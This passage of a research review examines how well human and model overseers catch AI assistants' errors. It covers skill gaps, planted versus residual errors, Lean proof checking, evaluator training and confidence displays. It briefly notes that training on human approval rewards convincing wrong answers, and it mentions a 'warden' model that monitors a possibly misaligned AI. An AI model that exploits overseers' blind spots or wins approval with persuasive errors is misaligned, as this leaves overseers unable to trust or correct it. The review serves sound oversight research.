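| 90% | 9 | 19% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Overseers of moderate skill lose the most from wrong advice. An overseer who knows nothing has nothing to lose, but also contributes nothing. Overseers at 10% and 90% skill both lose nine points, although the weaker one accepts nearly every error and the stronger one accepts about a fifth.

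The formula may help explain why the reader studies disagreed. Working alone, their least and most experienced groups were right on 35% to 69% of the cases the AI got wrong, and h·(1 − h) only varies between 21 and 25 points in that range. The actual losses ranged from 0 to 40 points, so the assumption about deference is too simple to predict the result of any one study. But if the true curve is also fairly flat in the middle, comparing students with specialists tells us little about overseers who, working alone, would rarely be right where the AI is wrong.

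Lucky guesses can hide the floor. Someone who knows nothing still gets half of two-option questions right alone, and if they always defer to the assistant, they lose all 50 of those percentage points on the questions it gets wrong. If people know a share k of the answers, guess the rest and defer a share 1 − k of the time, the loss is (1 − k²)/2, which rises steadily to 50 points as k falls to zero. A study with yes-or-no answers could therefore find the largest loss among people who were mostly guessing. The same people would lose almost nothing on a task such as finding the gap in a proof, where guesses almost never succeed.

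Loss also depends on how well the overseer would have done without the AI. That comparison matters in a hospital, which can switch its software off and let radiologists read alone. Someone who oversees a much stronger assistant usually could not do the task unaided, and the realistic alternative is to release the output unchecked. Loss is therefore the wrong measure for most oversight. The crowd workers tested by Xu and colleagues, for example, had little accuracy to lose on the model's errors but still got most of those questions wrong. It is better to count both the wrong outputs the overseer accepts and the right ones they reject, since an overseer who rejects everything accepts no errors.

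The evidence is clearer that less skilled overseers accept more errors. More skilled programmers fixed more of a coding agent's hidden defects, and stronger models rejected more flawed mathematical solutions. But less skilled overseers would miss more errors even if they never deferred to anyone, so these results don't show that the assistant's answer misled them.

### The gap, seniority and confidence

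Reader studies with a single AI can't separate the gap from other effects of inexperience. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that low confidence is not the cause. The less experienced programmers in their study missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident in the code they approved. But the study had only six beginners, which may be too few to detect a modest difference in confidence.

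Seniority doesn't seem to protect people outside their own field. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their expertise. They give the example of an experienced developer using an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer still has years of practice and perhaps a general habit of caution, but knows less about the task. If the developer now accepts more errors, seniority can't have been what prevented them before. However, the gap between the developer's skill and the agent's grows by exactly as much as the developer's skill falls, so the example can't show whether the lower skill or the wider gap is responsible.

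The overseer's skill may also decline over time. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. They cite studies in which people who used AI for long periods became less skilled or less vigilant. Suppose a programmer oversees coding agents for ten years and gets out of practice while the agents improve. The programmer is now more senior but further behind the assistant. They should catch a larger share of the errors than before if seniority protects people, but a smaller share if the gap matters. Reader studies are too short to test this.

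The best evidence that the assistant's strength matters comes from models that check other models. The same overseer caught a much smaller share of a stronger model's errors because they were harder to detect, not because it trusted the stronger model more. The accuracy gap between an assistant and its overseer may therefore be only a rough guide to how subtle the assistant's errors are, since a far more accurate assistant could still make obvious mistakes.

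### Planted errors and the errors that remain

Experimenters who write wrong suggestions choose errors they can score, usually ones that experts can recognise. But the developers of a strong assistant have probably removed many of its conspicuous errors, so a larger share of those that remain will be errors that nobody involved could detect.

Suppose a weaker assistant makes 40 errors in 1,000 outputs, 30 of them obvious and 10 subtle. Experts catch 80% of the obvious errors, novices catch 30%, and both groups catch 10% of the subtle ones. The developers then release a stronger assistant that makes 5 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones.

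| | Weaker assistant, 40 errors | Stronger assistant, 13 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by experts | 25 (63%) | 4.8 (37%) |
| Caught by novices | 10 (25%) | 2.3 (18%) |
| Missed by experts | 15 | 8.2 |

The experts' lead over the novices falls from 38 points to 19. If planted errors are mostly conspicuous, reader studies will exaggerate how well expertise protects people who oversee a strong assistant. In the study of Barrett's oesophagus, which used a real AI's mistakes, experts had no such lead. But some of a real AI's errors are comparatively easy for people to spot, as in the radiographers' study, so even a weak overseer may see something a strong assistant misses.

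Planted errors also vary a great deal in how often people fix them. Dissanayake and colleagues put one defect that the supplied tests did not detect into each of six programming tasks. Participants fixed it 8% of the time in one task and 75% in another, a larger gap than the one between beginners and advanced programmers. The easiest task was a billing program in which the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers knew which test would work because they had written the defect, but when a strong assistant makes an error by itself, there may be nobody who knows what to test.

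The outputs differ too. In a reader study, the wrong answer is usually a category from a short list or a mark on an image. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who oversee generative AI have to judge long texts or code, often without a single correct answer. Agents also take many steps before they deliver a result, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing only the result will miss some mistakes.

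Errors are also much more common in most reader studies than they would be with a strong assistant. This could matter because people seem to check more carefully after seeing a failure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some tasks contained a visible failure instead of a silent defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference may be due to chance, since only six people had a correct task in between, and participants did about equally well overall before and after seeing a visible failure. If the pattern is real, people overseeing an assistant that rarely fails visibly would get few reminders to be careful.

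Training on human approval may widen the difference between planted and real errors, because a wrong answer that convinces people earns the same reward as a right one.

### What overseers have that readers lack

A reader in a study has to give an answer, usually without outside help. Overseers may have more time, critiques of the output from other models, tools for testing it, and the option to withhold approval. Conditions that harm readers won't necessarily harm overseers who have these advantages.

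Extra time helps only if people know how to use it. Participants in the programming study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing a defect itself takes time, so these figures don't prove that slower checking would have led to more fixes.

The researchers' record of what participants did is more informative. In 65 of 71 attempts, participants did at least one check beyond the required tests. In 23, the only extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 attempts and recognised the problem in 30 of those. They failed to fix the defect in 43 attempts, 34 of them because they never produced such evidence. Most participants were willing to check but didn't know what might be wrong, and knowing that takes expertise.

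Other models can supply some of this expertise. Besides debate, *LLM Wardens* (2026) mentions models trained to criticise other models' output. It also proposes a "warden" model that follows a person's conversation with a possibly misaligned AI and can send the person private advice after each turn.

Adding more critics of the same kind has a limit, as Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, shows. Let α be the share of outputs that are wrong and c the share of those errors that lie in a blind spot common to all the critics. Each of m critics independently catches any other error with probability s. If every error that a critic catches is then repaired or rejected, the share of outputs that are still wrong is

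α·[c + (1 − c)·(1 − s)^m]

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, a fifth of those errors are in the blind spot, and each critic catches 60% of the remaining errors. One critic reduces the error rate to 5.2% and three reduce it to 2.5%, but no number of critics reduces it below 2%. A stronger assistant that is wrong only 4% of the time, but with half its errors in the blind spot, has the same 2% lower limit. More critics also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, five critics will flag about 23% of them. Gutiérrez argues that shrinking the blind spot requires something new, such as other evidence, tools, human expertise or formal checks.

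The way an AI presents its help can also affect how much its wrong advice misleads people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct with help from an AI assistant. They tended to over-rely on the assistant when it showed its verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Less leading help misled them less. A clinical study that always shows the AI's verdict may therefore overstate how much wrong advice harms the judgment of overseers who see only the evidence.

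Few reader studies offer the safeguard of withholding approval. But an overseer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones can only approve everything, approve nothing or choose at random. If an assistant is right 75% of the time, approving nothing is better than approving everything only if a wrong output does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. If it is right 95% of the time, that ratio must be more than 19. As assistants improve, overseers have less reason to withhold approval, even if they are no better at finding the remaining errors.

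### Checking without the skill to solve

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all possible groups. But if an AI produced a list of 300 names, any overseer with access to the friendship data could check all 44,850 pairs without knowing how the AI had found them.

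Mathematical proofs can have the same property. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Its formula is that of the more familiar determinant without the minus signs (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). The determinant can be computed quickly, but Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

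Both companies also supplied their proofs in a form that Lean, a proof checker, can verify step by step. A day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he understood little of the techniques so far, but he considered the proofs certified well beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal article.

Lean has no ability to solve open problems, so it could not have found these AI-written proofs. But it still rejects a proof with an invalid step, apart from any bugs in Lean itself. An overseer can therefore catch errors even when it is far worse than the AI at solving problems, if it has a method of checking that doesn't depend on that ability.

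Lean does not entirely remove the need for expertise. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article about the proofs, points out that Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one the mathematicians had in mind. Someone who knows the subject has to check the definitions and assumptions, although this is much less work than reading Anthropic's 73,000 lines of Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) similarly recommends several tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by an AI.

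People who rely on Lean still defer, but to the checker rather than the assistant. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Why read proofs anymore?*, a post on Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says that most new AI-assisted theorems are Lean-verified and that he wouldn't be the one to check the details of the others. This is safer than deferring to the assistant, because the persuasiveness of an argument doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof.

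Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, even without a formal checker. Aaronson describes a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. Researchers had looked for decades for an equally fast method that didn't use randomness. According to the paper by Khanna, Putterman and Song, an AI generated all the main ideas, and the three researchers then carefully verified and simplified them. They could check a solution that their field had failed to find, but they were experts in that field, and a novice could not have checked it.

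However, most tasks lack anything like Lean. No program can determine whether a treatment plan is wise or whether a lesion needs a biopsy, because nobody can fully specify what makes an answer correct. Gutiérrez notes that some false claims are easy to catch because they break a rule of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, while catching others takes about as much expertise as answering the question correctly. An overseer may also be unable to notice what an assistant has missed, even when its findings are easy to verify. In the Facebook example, an AI could wrongly report that no group of 300 exists, and nobody knows a quick way to check that.

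Not all mathematics is formally checked either. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Software developers often have a partial checker in the form of tests. Tests catch some errors, but code that passes them can still contain others, so a pass can give developers false confidence. Participants in the programming study knew that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, but one told the researchers that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". In six of the 71 attempts with a silent defect, participants relied on the required tests alone.

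### One overseer, two assistants

A hypothetical programmer would get 70% of a certain kind of task right alone. The programmer approves or rejects code for 1,000 of these tasks from an assistant that is right 75% of the time, then for another 1,000 from one that is right 95% of the time. The gap between the assistant's accuracy and the programmer's grows from 5 points to 25, while the programmer's skill and seniority stay the same.

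The claim that less skilled people lose more compares different people, so it predicts no change here, and neither do explanations based on seniority or a general lack of confidence. If the gap between the programmer and the assistant matters, the programmer would probably accept a larger share of the stronger assistant's errors. That share would probably rise further if the errors are also harder to see than those in reader studies. If a good checker is available, wrong advice that would harm a reader may hardly affect the result. The table illustrates these possibilities with invented numbers.

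| Assumption | Weaker assistant's 250 errors | Stronger assistant's 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the programmer's own qualities matter | 75 accepted (30%) | 15 accepted (30%) |
| A wider gap also increases deference | 75 accepted (30%) | 30 accepted (60%) |
| The stronger assistant's errors are also harder to see | 75 accepted (30%) | 45 accepted (90%) |
| A checker also removes 95% of errors beforehand | about 4 accepted | about 2 accepted |

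In the third row, the wider gap makes the programmer three times as likely to accept any given error from the stronger assistant. The stronger assistant is still safer to use, because it makes so few errors that the programmer accepts fewer in total.

This can reverse for a better overseer. Suppose the programmer accepts only 10% of the weaker assistant's errors but still accepts 90% of the stronger one's. The programmer then accepts 25 errors from the weaker assistant and 45 from the stronger. The programmer also rejects 225 of the weaker assistant's wrong outputs, which someone has to redo, compared with 5 of the stronger one's. Ignoring any correct outputs rejected by mistake, the stronger assistant leads to 220 fewer rejections but 20 more accepted errors. The weaker assistant is the better choice only if an accepted error is more than 11 times as bad as a rejected output.

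## Whether training evaluators narrows the gap

Researchers who find that inexperienced doctors follow wrong AI advice often recommend training. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), for example, calls young pathologists the most vulnerable group and urges teachers to cover the limits of AI early.

Training that helps evaluators may not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger ones. Suppose wrong advice lowers novices' accuracy by 40 points and experts' by 20. If a course cuts these losses to 30 and 10, the gap is still 20 points. The gap narrows only if novices gain more than experts, and testing this requires comparing trained and untrained people at both skill levels.

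### What each kind of training could change

Subject training teaches the field being judged, such as radiology, law or programming. It should improve discrimination, because people who know more have better independent evidence about whether an answer is right. It can close the gap between particular people by turning novices into experts, but later novices will be as vulnerable as before. It is also limited in weak-to-strong settings, where no course can bring people up to the assistant's level.

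AI literacy training teaches how AI systems work and how they fail. Someone who learns that language models sometimes invent facts has a reason to be suspicious, but still doesn't know which answers are wrong. On its own, this knowledge only makes people defer less. The novice in the earlier signal detection example, who was right 60% of the time alone, followed 93% of right advice and 68% of wrong advice. Suppose a lecture makes this novice follow only 75% of right advice, without improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong. They will then follow 37% of wrong advice. Their wrong-advice loss falls from 41 points to 22, but their overall accuracy also falls, from 81.6% to 79.5%. The lecture would look like a success in a study that measured only responses to wrong advice. AI literacy training can improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong if it also teaches them how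 to check an answer, for instance by looking up the sources it cites.

People can also practise with a particular assistant and get feedback on its errors. If they learn only how often it is right, they can adjust how much they defer to it. They can also get better at telling its good advice from its bad advice if they see which cases it gets wrong and the errors follow a pattern they can recognise.

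### Completed medical training

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, "training" means medical training, which 11 of the 21 participants had completed. None had formal education in AI. Each participant read four records of real children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two records, software suggested a decision and underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria.

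When the software was wrong, trainees got none of four decisions right and fully trained clinicians got four of six. When it was right, trainees got 11 of 16 right and trained clinicians got 9 of 16. The interaction between the software's correctness and completed training was significant (F(1,38) = 5.05, p = 0.031), and its direction fits the claim that wrong advice harms inexperienced people more. Trainees did 69 percentage points worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones, while trained clinicians did 10 points better. Without the software, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 65% and 68%.

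However, the results for wrong suggestions come from only ten decisions about two children. Trained clinicians gave all four of the right answers, which would happen about 7% of the time if medical training made no difference. For one of the children, called River in the study, there are also separate results without the software. Trainees were right about River in three of four decisions on their own and in neither of two with the wrong suggestion. Trained clinicians were right in neither of two on their own and in two of four with the wrong suggestion. These results also suggest that wrong suggestions do less harm to trained clinicians' decisions, but River's notes mistakenly included a sentence saying that River had autism.

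The researchers did not assign participants to complete their medical training, so something that comes with it, such as confidence, could explain the difference. Trained clinicians averaged 1.48 on a confidence scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.92 for trainees. The advanced residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' experiment had completed a rotation in breast imaging, but they also had more years of training overall. Both studies describe a gap between more and less experienced doctors without testing whether extra teaching would narrow it.

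### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran the randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

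The registration of the trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in awarded points for each part. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the most likely diagnosis alone, the two groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

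These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the adjusted drop there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The drop was probably larger among those who did.

The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training does not remove the harm, but it cannot show how much the training reduces it, because every participant was trained. The course halved the harm if untrained doctors would have scored 28 points lower with flawed recommendations, but gave no protection if they would have scored 14 points lower, as the trained doctors did. For the same reason, the trial cannot show whether the course helped weaker doctors more than stronger ones. The 14 points also include whatever the doctors gained from correct advice.

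A later trial suggests that some of the remaining harm is avoidable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again planted errors in three of six cases, this time with 72 AI-trained doctors. Those who also saw cues about the recommendations' likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. But this trial had no untrained doctors either, and neither did *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which involved 60 trained doctors.

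### Students with and without lessons on AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, compared trained and untrained people, although the training was very short. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text introduced ChatGPT in general terms. The other also explained how it works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, and took about three and a half minutes longer to read. The students then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

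*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, evaluating the answer and improving the prompt. Two days later, they and pupils who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out necessary information.

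The table shows how often each group accepted good and bad suggestions. A suggestion is a solution to a puzzle in the Estonian study and a prompt in the French study.

| Group | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian students, control text (17) | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Estonian students, AI literacy text (19) | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
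| French pupils, no workshop (40) | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
| French pupils, workshop (76) | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |

The text made the Estonian students less likely to accept solutions, whether right or wrong, but only the drop for right ones was statistically significant. Their discrimination between right and wrong solutions was about 10 points lower than the control group's, but the margin of error was roughly 24 points, so the text may not have affected it.

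Students who rejected a wrong solution usually did not find the right one. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong solutions and then answered correctly 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four remaining options. Teaching people to be suspicious of AI advice does little for those who can't solve the problem themselves. However, rejecting a right solution was more harmful here than it would usually be, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options, leaving the student no way to get the puzzle right.

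The French workshop mainly reduced the acceptance of bad prompts. This looks more like better discrimination, though the improvement in d′ was not significant (p = 0.150). Pupils who had attended were also about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after accepting a bad prompt (59.2% against 27.9%), and their final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3). But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the two groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Spotting an incomplete prompt is also easier than spotting a wrong answer, since the pupils had the full problem in front of them on paper.

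Neither study compared weaker students with stronger ones, so neither can show that the training narrowed the gap between them.

Short lessons have had mixed results in other experiments. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Simply making people defer more, or less, could not have reduced both. But when Peters and Scharlau urged people to be sceptical of an AI that classified images, performance tended to get worse, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*. The results may differ because the text taught people something they could use to judge the advice and the call for scepticism did not.

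Higher scores on an AI literacy questionnaire can't replace tests of how people respond to errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The French pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were almost uncorrelated with their performance on the science problems (r = 0.01).

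In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, and then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. The students who had started out weakest benefited most, which might look like a narrowing gap.

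But all the students attended the lecture, so the comparison shows the effect of consulting the chatbot, not of the training. Students who began with a good ranking also had less room to improve. The exercise gives little reason to think the lecture taught students to recognise bad advice. Students who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, and Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

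### Practice with the assistant's errors

A more targeted approach is to teach people where a particular assistant fails. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), by Mozannar and colleagues, proposed doing this with selected examples. Their later paper, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), used rules in ordinary language, taught to people before they start using the assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* also cites a 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues as evidence that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone if they train on their respective strengths and weaknesses.

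Onboarding could nevertheless widen the gap. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of scans from a hospital's new machines but only 40% of scans from an old one, which produces a fifth of the total. Working alone, novices are right on 50% of both kinds of scan, and more skilled readers on 80%. If nobody can tell which advice is wrong, both groups can match the assistant's overall accuracy of 80% by copying it. Onboarding then teaches everyone to ignore the assistant on scans from the old machine. The novices' accuracy rises to 82% and the skilled readers' to 88%.

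Both groups learned the same rule, but the skilled readers gain four times as much from it, because knowing where the assistant fails helps most when the reader can do better on those scans. Novices would gain more if they could pass scans from the old machine to a senior colleague, but someone overseeing an assistant that outperforms every human expert would have no better expert to refer cases to.

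In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of feedback with eight radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans. The radiologists first judged 75 cases alone and then with an AI's prediction. At least 30 days later, the researchers showed them their accuracy alone and with the AI, the AI's own accuracy, and how many of their changes of mind had been right. The radiologists then judged 100 cases, 50 of which they had seen before.

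On those 50 cases, the AI was right 70.0% of the time. The radiologists had scored 62.5% alone and 65.7% with the AI, and after the feedback they scored 64.7%. The feedback gave them good reason to defer more, but their agreement with the AI rose only from 75.5% to 78.4% across all cases. The feedback may not have caused even that small rise, because in the second round the radiologists saw the AI's prediction before forming their own opinion. The experiment had eight radiologists and no control group, so it cannot show whether weaker radiologists gained more than stronger ones.

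The undergraduates in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* adjusted more readily, learning over a few questions how far to rely on the assistant when the researchers revealed the right answers. But the assistant was either right every time or wrong every time, so they only needed to learn how much to defer. Seeing errors can also make people defer too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing about as well as expected.

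Practice may also help people judge their own accuracy, and therefore when to defer. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to recognise cancerous blood cells from 100 images with feedback. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and expressed its confidence differently to different groups. Practising with poorly calibrated AI made the novices better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave more closely matched how often they were right. The AI's original probabilities were often overcautious, which may have discouraged the novices from being too certain. But the final test included no AI advice, so it could not show whether the novices had become better at resisting errors, and the study had no experts for comparison.

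All this feedback depends on someone knowing the right answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that doctors often never find out whether a diagnosis was correct. Overseers of a very strong assistant would have the same problem. Practising on easier tasks with known answers would prepare them only if the assistant fails in similar ways on harder tasks.

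A direct test of whether training narrows the gap would also have to be large. Among the Estonian students, the share of wrong advice each student accepted had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, partly because each saw only four wrong solutions. With that much variation, a study would need about 1,050 people, split equally among trained novices, untrained novices, trained experts and untrained experts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit 10 points larger for novices than for experts. Giving each person more wrong advice to judge would reduce the number of people needed, but it might teach the untrained groups to expect errors.

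## Whether adjusting deference narrows the gap

Developers can change how and when people see the assistant's answer instead of training evaluators. They can hide it until the person has given their own answer, show how sure the assistant is, or withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Many of these measures mainly change how often people follow the assistant. That can narrow the gap between novices' and experts' losses from wrong advice without making anyone better at spotting errors.

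In the earlier signal detection example, a stricter threshold reduced the gap between the novice's and the expert's losses from wrong advice to 13 points, down from 32. But it also lowered the novice's overall accuracy without changing the expert's, so the gap in accuracy widened.

### What would count as narrowing the gap

A study has to compare people with and without the measure, at different levels of skill, on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. For each skill group, let W be the change in accuracy that the measure causes where the AI is wrong, and R the change where it is right. The interaction of all three variables is

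(W − R for novices) − (W − R for experts)

A measure can produce a large interaction without improving a novice's sensitivity. The novice who became stricter gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost 7 where it was right, so the interaction is 26 points if the measure doesn't affect the expert. Under the same assumption, a novice whose sensitivity rose from 1 to 2 would gain 23 points where the AI was wrong and lose nothing where it was right, an interaction of only 23. Researchers therefore also need to report W and R separately.

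Almost no studies have tested whether adjusting deference narrows the gap. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) came closest. Its experiment on withholding advice compared two groups of clinicians but did not test the difference between them for significance. Most other studies report a single average across all participants.

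### Answering first and cognitive forcing

People who answer before they see the AI's advice have something to compare it with. Answering first helps them tell right advice from wrong if working out an answer gives them evidence they would otherwise have missed. If they just defend their first answer, it only makes them less likely to follow the advice, whether right or wrong. Answering first is at best a partial safeguard, since the doctors and students in Hedman and colleagues' ear infection study did so and still gave up about half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them.

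Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 doctors at four levels of experience each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The doctors answered first on their own, then after seeing ten diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT, and finally after seeing its reasoning. The less experienced doctors did significantly worse than the specialists at first, but the difference was no longer significant after they saw the list. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, doctors rarely improved, and seeing the reasoning didn't help. However, the researchers counted "no change" and "worse" together, and a list without the right diagnosis could hardly have improved anyone's answer, so the result doesn't show how many right answers doctors gave up at any level of experience.

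People also use their confidence in their initial answer to decide whether to switch. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Using confidence this way helps only if people are more confident when they are right, and AI can weaken this link. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of early tooth decay, AI support made people more confident in both right and wrong answers. Confidence became a poorer guide to whether students and general dentists were right, while specialist radiologists' confidence still differed more clearly between right and wrong answers.

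Cognitive forcing is a broader term for designs that interrupt automatic acceptance, for instance by making people wait for a suggestion or commit to an answer first. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), analysed results from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals.

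| Condition | Correct on all meals | Correct where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with a simple explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing cut the wrong-advice loss from 41 points to 22 but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Judging by the overall figures, accuracy where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Agreement with wrong advice fell further, from 64% to 48%. If people had only become more reluctant to agree, their agreement with right advice would have fallen to about 57% rather than 67%. Forcing therefore seems to have made people somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, although this estimate is rough because "agreement" includes answers people would have given anyway.

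The researchers worried that forcing might mostly help people who already enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Where the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy by 21 points for people high in this trait and 17 points for people low in it. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement ingredient, the gains were 9 and 3 points, and only the 9-point gain was statistically significant. The 6-point difference between those gains has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it may be due to chance. People low in need for cognition were also over 20 points less accurate overall with AI help, though the trait isn't a measure of skill.

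Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric judgements about violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective designs frustrating. Even a well-designed pause can't help people who lack the knowledge to detect the error.

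### Confidence displays

If the assistant shows how sure it is, people can follow it when it is confident and rely on themselves when it isn't. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the assistant is right with probability c. The evaluator has independent evidence that favours the other answer by odds of e to 1. The evaluator should follow the assistant if

c / (1 − c) > e

If an assistant is right 90% of the time, the odds that its answer is correct are 9 to 1. An expert whose evidence against that answer is 20 to 1 should overrule it, but someone who is guessing has even odds and should follow the assistant whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A display that shows 90% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Experts can combine the displayed confidence with their own evidence. People without such evidence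 can only follow the assistant more or less often, without knowing when to do so.

The next table compares three displays for an assistant that is right 90% of the time. It assumes that a novice is right 55% of the time and a skilled reader 80% of the time on every kind of case, and that both follow either their own judgment or the assistant's, whichever is more likely to be right.

| Display | Novice's accuracy | Skilled reader's accuracy |
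|---|---|---|
| "90% sure" on every case | 90% | 90% |
| Sure on 80% of cases (right on 97.5% of them), unsure on 20% (right on 60%) | 90% | 94% |
| Sure on 85% of cases (right on all of them), unsure on 15% (right on a third) | 93% | 97% |

The second display helps only the skilled reader, because the assistant is more accurate than the novice even when its confidence is low. The third display helps both readers because it separates right answers from wrong ones much more sharply, but the skilled reader gains about twice as much. A confidence signal can therefore eliminate the harm from wrong advice, as the third display does, and still widen the accuracy gap between the two readers.

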